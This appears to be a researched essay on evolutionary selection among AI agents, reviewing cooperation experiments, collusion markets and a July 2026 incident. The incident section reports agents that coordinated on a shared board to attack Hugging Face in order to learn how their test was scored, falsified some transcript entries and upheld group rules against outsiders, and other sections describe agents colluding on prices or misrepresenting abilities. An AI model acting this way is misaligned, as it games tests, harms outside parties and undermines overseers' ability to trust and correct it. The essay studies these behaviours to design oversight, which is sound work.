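In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires DNA. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI will meet all three because companies will run many agents with different goals and skills, developers will build new versions from old ones, and the agents that work best, or seem to, will spread.

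He then argues that selection will favour selfish agents, meaning agents that spread at the expense of others, with or without any intent. Suppose one agent has the rule "never break the law" and another has the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more options, so it will tend to outperform the first. Likewise, an agent that is deeply embedded in a company's daily operations will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies towards the more effective agents and towards checking them less. Kinship won't protect people, because AIs resemble each other far more than they resemble us. (He states Hamilton's rule backwards, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to exceed relatedness, but his point survives the correction.)

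The main published criticism is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Dogs meet the conditions too, and people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild. Fierce competition between companies doesn't always make a technology more dangerous either, since flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe, because people also breed fighting dogs, and they agree with Hendrycks that AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger.

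Inspection can favour whatever traits it fails to detect, even if no agent intends to deceive. The trait of anarchistic honeybee workers, for example, can spread because their eggs escape removal. This weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's objections to the idea that an agent might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They call the argument circular because the agent would have to be selfish already to do so. Their better objection is that the hidden trait would have to build up over many versions without developers noticing and selecting against it.

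*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The disagreement should be about which scenario applies, since Hendrycks's conclusion follows much more easily in an ecosystem. In either scenario, variation would differ from variation in biology. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) points out that DNA mutates at random, whereas an AI that designs its successor would choose the direction of change.

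### How AI behaviour gets copied

AI behaviour can spread by at least four routes:

| Route | What carries the behaviour forward | What does the selecting |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses | A score |
| Release | A whole version of a model | The developer |
| Purchase | A product that stays on the market | Customers |
| Passing on text or tools | Prompts (written instructions), notes and programs | Whoever keeps and reuses them, including other agents |

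In training that rewards high scores, a model produces many responses, and the training process adjusts its weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The competitors are behaviours within one model. Hendrycks describes an AI that trained on a boat-racing game and learned to circle the same three targets for points instead of finishing the race. In 2025, El and Zou fine-tuned (further trained) agents to compete for an audience's approval. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents' harmful behaviour also increased, although the training rewarded approval.

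Both sides of the debate over release decisions rely on historical examples. Hendrycks argues that developers replaced chess programs whose rules people could inspect with systems that perform better but are harder to understand. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer. Neither comparison shows a developer choosing a version because it contributed less than its rivals, so they provide little evidence about cheating in particular.

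Customers may reward an agent for seeming useful as well as for being useful. In a 2024 simulation by Zhao and colleagues, restaurants run by AI agents competed for customers, who were also AI agents, and the quality of what the restaurants offered improved. But in an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026), agents bidding for contracts developed ways to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. These agents changed by rewriting their own instructions, not because unsuccessful agents disappeared. The experiment therefore shows that buyers can reward deception, but not that their choices have spread it through a population of products.

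Researchers can test the fourth route, passing on text, quite cheaply, because they can copy a prompt without retraining a model.

### Inherited strategies in the Donor Game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind with agents based on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Twelve agents each start with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs them at random and makes one agent in each pair the donor. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives. If every donor gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units, but each agent can do better in the short run by keeping its units.

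No two agents are paired twice, so cooperation has to depend on reputation. A donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the agent who received that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write modified versions for themselves. The process runs for ten generations.

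Vallinder and Hughes ran this five times with each of three models. Cooperation increased in populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined with GPT-4o. Only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. In those three, agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. This suggests a threshold that a population must pass early on, though five runs are too few to establish one.

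Reputation can support cooperation here. If donors refuse to help agents that recently gave little, free riders can't invade when qb > c, where c is what the donor gives, b is what the recipient gets and q is the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record. With b equal to 2c, donors need to know the record more than half the time. But this rule doesn't stop second-order free riders, which in this game are agents that give to everyone. Stopping them requires rules that treat refusing a free rider differently from refusing a cooperator, and those rules require information about the recipient's earlier partners. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only one round of history, cooperation grew less with Claude and stopped growing with Gemini.

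Another version of the experiment allowed costly punishment, in which a donor could spend some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Average resources rose somewhat with Claude, fell substantially with Gemini and barely changed with GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and wasted a lot of resources. Claude agents punished in only 0.06%, or about four of 7,200 encounters if the percentage covers both games played in each generation. So few punishments can't have removed many free riders. The threat may have deterred them, or Claude's improvement may be partly chance, since its results varied widely between runs.

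It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may simply tend to rewrite strategies in one direction, as biased mutation would.

Later studies changed both the game and the models. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had language models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and let the more successful ones spread. When the models criticised and refined their strategies first, the aggressive ones improved, while the cooperative and neutral ones did not change significantly. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents compared payoffs and switched strategies in a version of Boyd and Richerson's punishment model. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation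 LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extended the comparison to newer models from several providers, and *Not a Monolith* (2026) looked at differences between Chinese laboratories.

### A market that selects for wrong answers

Pilgrim and colleagues addressed biased rewriting by adding a control without selection. They gave 20 agents the same multiplication problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents didn't know the payment rules or receive any feedback, so they couldn't plan around the rules.

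One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, which means an agent broke even at 80% accuracy. The other charged one unit for each token (a short piece of text) that the agent wrote and nothing for mistakes. In the control, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. These are the averages from ten runs:

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
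|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote out their working were more accurate, but they used more tokens and went bankrupt sooner. An agent that uses 309 tokens a round loses 209 units each round and lasts five rounds, while one that uses 160 loses 60 and lasts 17. Prompts that told the agent to skip the working therefore spread. In the control, which had no selection, accuracy rose, though the rise wasn't statistically significant. Rewriting alone may have pushed prompts towards more careful work, but selection in the token market overcame any such tendency.

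This result complicates the domestication argument. Whoever sets the price of tokens acts as a breeder, and the breeder got cheap agents that were nearly always wrong. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge a similar problem in farming, where potato breeders sometimes ended up with poisonous plants. A customer who checked the answers would soon reject these agents, so the result applies mainly to work that nobody checks.

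### Cheating other agents and cheating people

Agents in the token market cheat by taking payment from customers and then failing them. They don't cheat one another, because they never interact. In the Donor Game, which has no customers, an agent that keeps its units exploits other agents.

An agent can cooperate in one of these relationships and cheat in the other. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tian in which two selling agents could coordinate their prices with strategic guidance from another language model. Such agents cooperate with each other at the buyers' expense. If they punished any seller that cut its price, they would be policing effectively by the biological definition, and buyers would be worse off. Vallinder and Hughes end by asking how to produce agents that cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude against people.

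Biological enforcers protect their own interests. A honeybee worker that eats another worker's egg makes room for a brother, who is more closely related to her than the egg she ate, and a legume that starves a useless nodule saves its own carbon. But an institution that oversees AI agents wants them to protect somebody else, such as a customer or the public. Suppose two agents each earn 5 units when they compete and 8 when they fix prices. An agent that reports the arrangement loses 3 units, and the buyers benefit. If earnings decide which agents get copied, reporting will die out unless the institution covers that loss.

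The institution can do that, since it may control the copying as well as the payments. But it has its own interests. Darwin wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", and a company that selects agents for revenue may accept ones that overcharge its customers.

### Copies of one model

Hendrycks expects kinship to make AIs favour each other over people. But relatedness is hard to apply to copies, because it compares how similar two partners are with how similar random members of the population are. If every agent runs on the same model, random members are already identical, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. If half of a large population runs on one model and half on another, agents that work only with copies of themselves have a relatedness of 1 to their partners, while agents that work with random partners have a relatedness of 0. Two identical copies can therefore have almost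 any relatedness, depending on the rest of the population.

Selection among AI agents also depends on what the agents inherit. Pilgrim's agents all had the same weights, so selection could act only on their prompts. In eight of the ten token market runs, every prompt in the final population descended from a single founder.

Identical weights don't guarantee cooperation either. All 12 agents in each GPT-4o population were copies of one model, yet they gave less over the generations. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own units, and selection favoured the strategies of the richest agents rather than the model they shared. The game didn't test Hendrycks's prediction, because it included no people for the copies to exclude. Copies might also act together without kin selection, because the same model tends to respond the same way to the same situation.

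Copying also limits what an enforcer achieves by stopping an agent. When a legume starves a nodule, fewer bacteria of that strain return to the soil, but shutting down one copy of a model leaves its weights unchanged, and anyone with access can start another copy with the same prompt. Every bankruptcy in Pilgrim's markets changed only the mix of prompts, not Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself. Deleting a prompt is therefore enough if the prompt caused the cheating, but a tendency that lies in the weights can reappear under a new prompt.

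Retraining changes a model's weights, and so changes every copy of the new version at once. Honeybees and legumes cannot do this to their cheaters. Retraining can also change traits that nobody meant to alter, much as a mutation in lasR affects more than protease. Betley and colleagues, cited by Pilgrim and colleagues, fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly in areas unrelated to code.

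## Whether AI agents police one another

An operator can retrain a model or delete a prompt that causes cheating, but somebody has to notice the cheating first. In a honeybee colony, the workers notice it. In a company that runs thousands of AI agents, the agents working alongside a cheater are often best placed to notice. So far there is little evidence that they would police each other well. In laboratory games, most language models seldom punish each other, and groups that can punish often end up worse off. In an incident in July 2026, hundreds of agents held each other to rules, but the rules served their own effort to cheat on a test.

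### Agents that prefer to reward

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had run with people in 2006. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in its group's pot. The pot grows by 60%, and the group's members share it equally. In one of the groups, members can then spend up to 20 further tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes away three. The agents can't talk, and their names change every round so that none can build a reputation.

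These are some of the results. The last three rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer:

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
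| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

All four conventional models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. The least cooperative model, o1-mini, contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, and it often explained that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the opposite.

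High contributions in the group with sanctions don't show that sanctions produced them. GPT-4o never punished anyone, and a model that is inclined to cooperate may both join that group and contribute a lot. Where agents did punish, punishment seems to have done more harm than good. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but punishment destroys four tokens for each one the punisher spends, because the target loses three more. The o3-mini agents in the table hardly changed their contributions over the game. Without punishment, they should have earned 40 + 0.6 × 11.07, or 46.6 tokens a round, but they earned 41.5. By this calculation (the author's own), each agent spent about 1.3 tokens a round on punishment, which wiped out over three quarters of what the group had gained by cooperating.

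Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these tests in early 2025 and could afford only one run each of o1-preview and of o3-mini at high effort. The contrast between the two kinds of model may not hold for newer ones.

### Punishment that lowers contributions

When four people play this sort of game together for ten rounds, the option to punish raises the average contribution in the final round by about 12 tokens out of 20. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, repeated the game with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models that come in several sizes. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four agents. After seeing what the others had given, an agent could anonymously pay 1 token to take 3 from any of them.

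| Model size (billions of weights) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Extra punishment per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Contributions fell at every size. In three of the six models, agents also punished high contributors more than low ones. People in some societies do this too, and it can be revenge by free riders against those who punished them. The agents weren't taking revenge, because the punishment an agent received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it gave in the next.

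Punishment of generous agents doesn't explain why contributions fell. They fell most in the 3-billion model, where punishment was unrelated to how much an agent gave. They also fell slightly in the 32-billion model, even though it mostly punished the right agents.

A better explanation may be that punishment can deter only a target that adjusts its behaviour. People in these games change their contributions in response to what happens. Teo found that the models mostly kept contributing what they had at the start, and didn't cut back even when told that a round was the last. Punishing such a player uses up tokens without changing what it contributes. Teo himself blames the cost of the punishment stage, because calling the punishments "fees" or "deductions" made no consistent difference. That result makes it unlikely that the wording was the problem, but it doesn't establish that the cost was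 responsible.

These models are small, and Teo's paper is a working draft. He warns that who got punished changed a lot with the wording, and that his software counted any answer it couldn't read as zero punishment.

### Voluntary punishment in a market

Agents might punish more sensibly if they could talk and remember who had cheated them. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) gave 18 agents both abilities. The agents all ran on the model DeepSeek-V3 and traded three goods. Each agent could make only one good. It lost 1 unit for each item it made and gained 3 units for each item of the other two goods it consumed. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Every agent was instructed to care only about its own total.

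After round 50, Ng and Shen began adding simple programs that always cheated. By round 151 there were 16 of them among 34 traders. The researchers compared eight versions of the market. In one, an agent could anonymously spend 1 unit to take 3 from any other agent. In another, it could file a complaint with a court. The table shows how much the average honest agent earned:

| Version of the market | Rounds 1–50, before the cheating programs | All 200 rounds |
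|---|---|---|
| Talk only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Complaints to a court | 206 | 852 |
| Voluntary punishment | 189 | 685 |

Voluntary punishment came last of the eight versions and the court second to last. Ng and Shen attribute this to agents leaving the punishing to others, the second-order free-rider problem, but that can't be the full explanation. If nobody punishes, the market works just like the one with talk only, so honest agents should earn about the same in both. Instead they earned 41% less with voluntary punishment in the first 50 rounds, when there were no cheating programs to punish. Perhaps the agents were punishing each other, or the option to punish distracted them from trading.

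Chance may also have played a part, because Ng and Shen ran each version only once. In a later test of their best version, where a neutral program could carry out trades for both sides, they replaced the simple cheating programs with hostile language-model agents. The first set of hostile instructions raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the clumsy saboteurs gave the others more chances to trade, but the result also suggests that single runs can vary a lot. The 43% shortfall with voluntary punishment, measured over the whole run, is harder to attribute to chance.

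### Rules that agents write for themselves

Agents that won't punish spontaneously might do so if they have agreed to it in advance. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let groups of six agents write their own rules, starting from none. The agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and played three games. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two rule changes, and the group adopted those that won a majority. Other groups received rules from an optimiser, a program that had tested many versions beforehand and kept the ones that worked best. A third set of groups had no rules.

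In one of the games, a public goods game, each agent received 10 tokens a round, the pot grew by half, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. The optimiser's best rules for this game required agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend 1 token punishing a player who had given less. Groups with optimised rules scored 0.472 on an index of productivity, survival and conflict, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.336 for groups without rules.

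Of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules across all three games, 29 adopted penalties, such as a smaller share of resources for anyone who contributed too little, but none asked members to pay to punish each other. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing agents are reluctant to legislate sanctions against their own members. Their data support a narrower claim. The agents were willing to have penalties but expected the system or an overseer to apply them, which would spare members the burden of enforcement. Nothing in the simulation applied the penalties, so each agent read the rule and decided whether to comply.

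It is also doubtful that punishment explains the optimised rules' better score. The paper's appendix defines conflict in the public goods game as the share of tokens that players spent on punishment, and that figure is zero in all 120 runs. By that definition, nobody punished anyone, even in groups whose rules required it. The threat of punishment may have kept everyone contributing, or the agents may have contributed 10 tokens because the rules told them to, in which case the punishment rule had no effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because no group received the instruction to contribute without the threat.

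The researchers then changed the game so that the pot shrank by a quarter instead of growing. Contributing now made everyone poorer, but groups with the optimised rules kept contributing. They scored 0.477, compared with 0.513 for groups without rules and 0.536 for groups that wrote their own. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can sustain a harmful rule as easily as a useful one, but among obedient agents a written instruction may be enough to sustain a harmful rule.

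The games give little reason to expect useful policing from agents left to themselves, though some models punish more often than others. In the Donor Game, Gemini agents punished far more often than Claude agents did.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 discovered they could leave messages for each other on a shared board. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

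Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' private reasoning.

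An agent that wanted to police the others could have refused to join, objected, or warned a person. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They took part because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher pointed out that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests on the board.

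In Wijk and colleagues' account, no agent's warning interrupted the attack. The attack faded early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time, probably because some outside process had shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

The agents did uphold rules of their own. They could place a "hold" on something they shared, veto a plan, or claim ownership of a piece of work. In one case, a shared file disappeared. Only its owner was supposed to replace it, but the owner didn't answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked at how another agent had handled a similar situation, then announced a countdown so that anyone could object. Nobody did, so it replaced the file. The owner later thanked it and held off making further changes. Another agent noticed that many others were violating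 a hold and decided to respect it anyway.

These rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. Another found that somebody had changed its work despite a hold, and planned to change it back and post a veto.

Agents also pressed each other to make sacrifices. Some experiments would probably make the agent that ran them fail its own task, but any information they produced would help everybody else. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that its own attempt was already worthless and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent appears to have given in, reasoning partly that fairness required it.

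By the biological definition, the agents that made these sacrifices were cooperators. An agent that used the group's findings and then broke its promise would have been close to a cheater. But the pressure came from persuasion rather than a penalty, so it was much weaker than the egg-eating in a beehive. The agents' rules also resembled a price-fixing agreement among sellers because they served the group at outsiders' expense.

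To police its members, a group has to know who did what. Anyone could post on the board under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, which proves that the sender holds a particular key. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

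### How far the evidence from the attack goes

The agents in this incident were unusual. About 95% were copies of a highly persistent research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without some of its usual safeguards. Nearly all the transcripts come from agents that used the board, so they provide little evidence about any agents that didn't use it. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, agreed the questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They didn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the examples the investigators found were small tests.

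Three people couldn't read nearly all the material in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. AI agents were therefore inspecting other agents, and the inspectors were copies of a model that had taken part in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made the results too charitable. They also made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have detected any. They still considered the inspectors indispensable, because people alone couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available.

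### Reporting instead of punishing

An agent that sees misconduct could report it to the people who run the system instead of punishing the cheater itself. They can investigate and, if necessary, cut off the cheater's access. Reporting avoids several of the problems in the games. It takes little effort, so agents have less reason to leave it to others, and the reporter needs no power over the cheater.

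One report may also be enough, whereas honeybee workers have to find nearly every egg. If each of n witnesses independently has a chance p of reporting what it sees, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of the 533 witnesses on the board during the attack independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 99.5%. With a 0.1% chance each, it would still be 41%. But copies of one model tend to act alike, so their decisions aren't independent, and even 533 of them may produce no report. An operator could improve the odds by mixing different models in a group, or by adding a few agents whose main task is to report problems.

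Reports of cheating can be useful even when most of them are wrong. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 agents are cheating, and that other agents report half of the cheaters and mistakenly report 1% of the honest agents. The operator receives about 110 reports, of which only ten are correct. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that a check is worthwhile only when the chance of finding a cheater is above 2%. Checking agents at random isn't worthwhile, because only 0.2% of them cheat, but checking reported agents is, because about 9% of them do.

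A report should lead to an investigation, not directly to a penalty. On the same figures, if the operator shut down every reported agent, it would remove about 100 honest agents to catch ten cheaters. An agent could also get rid of a competitor by accusing it.

Malicious reports could make the channel useless as well as unfair. If somebody files 1,000 false accusations in the example above, the share of correct reports falls from 9% to 0.9%, and checking them is no longer worth the effort. An operator could limit the number of reports from each source and give less weight to sources that have often been wrong. This would require agents to have identities that others can't forge. The limit should apply to whoever controls the agents, because somebody with a grudge could get around a limit on each agent by starting more copies.

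Ng and Shen's market offers some evidence about which accusations do the most damage. Honest agents could check vague claims against a public record of trades, and these claims had little effect. The most effective hostile agents cited a real trade from the record, then added a claim that nobody could verify, such as that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else. They sent 1,099 of these messages, and honest agents made 28.5% fewer trades with each other between rounds 51 and 100 than when they faced only the simple cheating programs. The hostile agents also made 766 trade offers as bait, so the accusations may account for only part of the fall. Still, a reporting channel would be safer if it required agents to state what another agent did and where the evidence is, and discarded claims about motives.

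Charging agents for false reports can also deter honest reports. In Ng and Shen's court, filing a complaint cost 1 unit. A victim that won received 3 units in compensation, and an agent whose complaint failed paid a further fine of 2. A victim therefore gained 2 units by winning and lost 3 by losing, so it needed to be more than 60% sure of winning before a complaint was worthwhile. A bystander had no reason to file, since the compensation went to the victim. Ng and Shen think the fee and the fine are why agents seldom took cheaters to court. A reporting channel for AI agents could instead charge nothing for honest mistakes and penalise only reports that the sender knew to be false, though proving what the sender knew may be difficult.

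The channel should probably also be private. On the board, agents persuaded each other to give up their chances of success, and they could put similar pressure on an agent that announced it was about to report the group. Agents would need to know that the channel exists and what to report there. An agent with no approved way to raise a concern might stay silent, or it might contact outsiders because of a misunderstanding.

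Operators could test such a channel much as Ratnieks and Visscher tested honeybees with eggs from workers and queens. An operator could stage misconduct in front of some agents and harmless but unusual behaviour in front of others, then count the reports. This would measure how often agents report cheating and how often they accuse the innocent.

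## Sanctions and access rules imposed on AI agents by those who run them

Companies that run AI agents are well placed to act on reports of misconduct because they control the computing power, passwords and market access that agents need, much as a legume controls the carbon supply to its root nodules. In simulated markets, automatic penalties have reduced collusion between agents far more than written rules did. But the agents in those markets couldn't return under a new name, as real agents might. Another approach is to tie an agent's access to the identity that makes it accountable, so that it loses access if it abandons that identity.

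### What an operator can take away

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) starts from the measures that governments use against cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices or divide up customers. Governments fine the companies, bar them from public contracts and sometimes imprison their executives. An operator of AI agents could instead lower an agent's score in training, or lower its reputation so that it gets less valuable work. It could also take away tools, memory or contact with other agents, move the agent to a probationary pool, suspend it or ban it permanently.

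Score penalties can work on agents that learn from their scores. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs reliably learned to collude by trial and error. Chica's team then subtracted a penalty from a program's learning signal whenever its price was above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty increased, and large penalties almost eliminated it.

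A rule this simple would also punish a seller that charges more because its product is better. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh sanctions could make agents too cautious to cooperate in useful ways. Many agents based on language models don't keep learning from a score while they work, so a fine affects them only if they read about it and adapt, or if the operator uses the results to decide which agents to keep.

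### Fines for dividing up a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether fines stop language-model agents from colluding. Two agents act as firms that sell the same two products, and each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival can. In every round, both firms decide how much of each product to make. The more they make of a product, the lower its price. They can't talk, but they see past prices, quantities and profits. They can collude by each leaving one product to the other firm.

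The experiment is modelled on an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which firms had a reason to collude. The price of each product was 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity, and each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. By the author's own calculation, if the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price is then 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it makes 60 units and earns 1,800, and the price rises to 70. Dividing the market this way gains each firm 356 a round, and customers pay about 11% more.

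Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a market without rules, a market where the agents' prompts banned collusion, and a market with a "governance graph". The graph is a public list of the states an agent can be in (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the events that move it between them. One program checks for signs of collusion, such as a single firm dominating a product, and another applies the penalties. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of 200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Firms that go back to competing can earn credits that reduce their fines.

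These fines can deter collusion if the program detects it often enough. With Lin's figures, a 35% fine takes 630 from a firm that gained 356 by colluding, so the program must catch more than about 56% of colluding rounds. A 100% fine takes 1,800, so catching 20% is enough.

The researchers ran each version 90 times. They scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), according to how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than under ordinary competition:

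| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforced penalties lowered the score in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A written ban reduced the average score of paired Grok-4 Fast agents from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised that of paired GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60.

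This is good evidence that enforcement works better than a prompt, but it doesn't show that the fines caused the difference. Agents in the enforced market also received an update every round on their status and how to recover, whereas the written ban never changed. A version with updates but no fines would have separated the two effects. The penalties also didn't fully deter agents, since the program imposed 427 fines and took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

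The collusion score may exaggerate the improvement. The program that detected collusion used some of the same measures as the score, so agents could do better on both by spreading their production more evenly, even if customers didn't pay less. The fall in profits doesn't prove that customers paid less, because it may partly reflect the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

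### Preventing cheating instead of punishing it

Ng and Shen adapted the governance graph for one of the eight versions of their marketplace. Their program sanctioned any agent that cheated in more than 40% of its recent trades, or cheated the same partner at least three times in five rounds. It also sanctioned agents that produced little or completed fewer than two trades in five rounds. The sanctions began with a warning, followed by fines of 2, 4 and 6 units, then a three-round suspension.

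Honest agents earned 1,288 units over the whole run in the market with the governance graph and 1,209 in the market with talk only. They earned 318 in both markets during the first 50 rounds, before any cheating programs arrived. In the last 50 rounds, when those programs were most numerous, honest agents earned 319 with the graph and 283 without it. Fines couldn't deter the programs because they always cheated, so most of the benefit probably came from suspension, though a suspended program could return after three rounds. The rule about completed trades could also penalise an honest agent that nobody wanted to trade with, much as a legume starves an unlucky cooperator.

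A neutral mediator did better, with honest agents earning 1,556. When both traders handed a deal to the mediator, it carried out the exchange, so neither could take the other's goods without delivering its own. The mediator charged nothing, and agents used it for 58% of their trades. Like the inheritance of mitochondria from one parent, it removes the opportunity to cheat, so nobody has to find the cheater afterwards. Each version was run only once, so the governance graph's small advantage over talk could easily be chance.

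*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, with six models and four games. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get 2 units each and two cheaters get 1 each. If only one player cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Without further rules, a player gets more by cheating, whatever the other does.

A contract can change that by requiring anyone who cheats to give the other player 2 units. A lone cheater then ends with 1 unit, less than it would get by cooperating. When one player cheats, the other gets 2 units in compensation if it cooperates but only 1 unit if it cheats too. A mediator can have the same effect if it cooperates when both players let it decide and cheats when only one of them does. A player that decides for itself then gets at most 1 unit.

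In the experiments, agents proposed contracts or mediators and voted on them. Other agents played the same partner repeatedly, or met new partners and saw their records. A score of 0 means that everyone cheated, and 1 means that everyone cooperated:

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the partner's record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
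| Reputation, with records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

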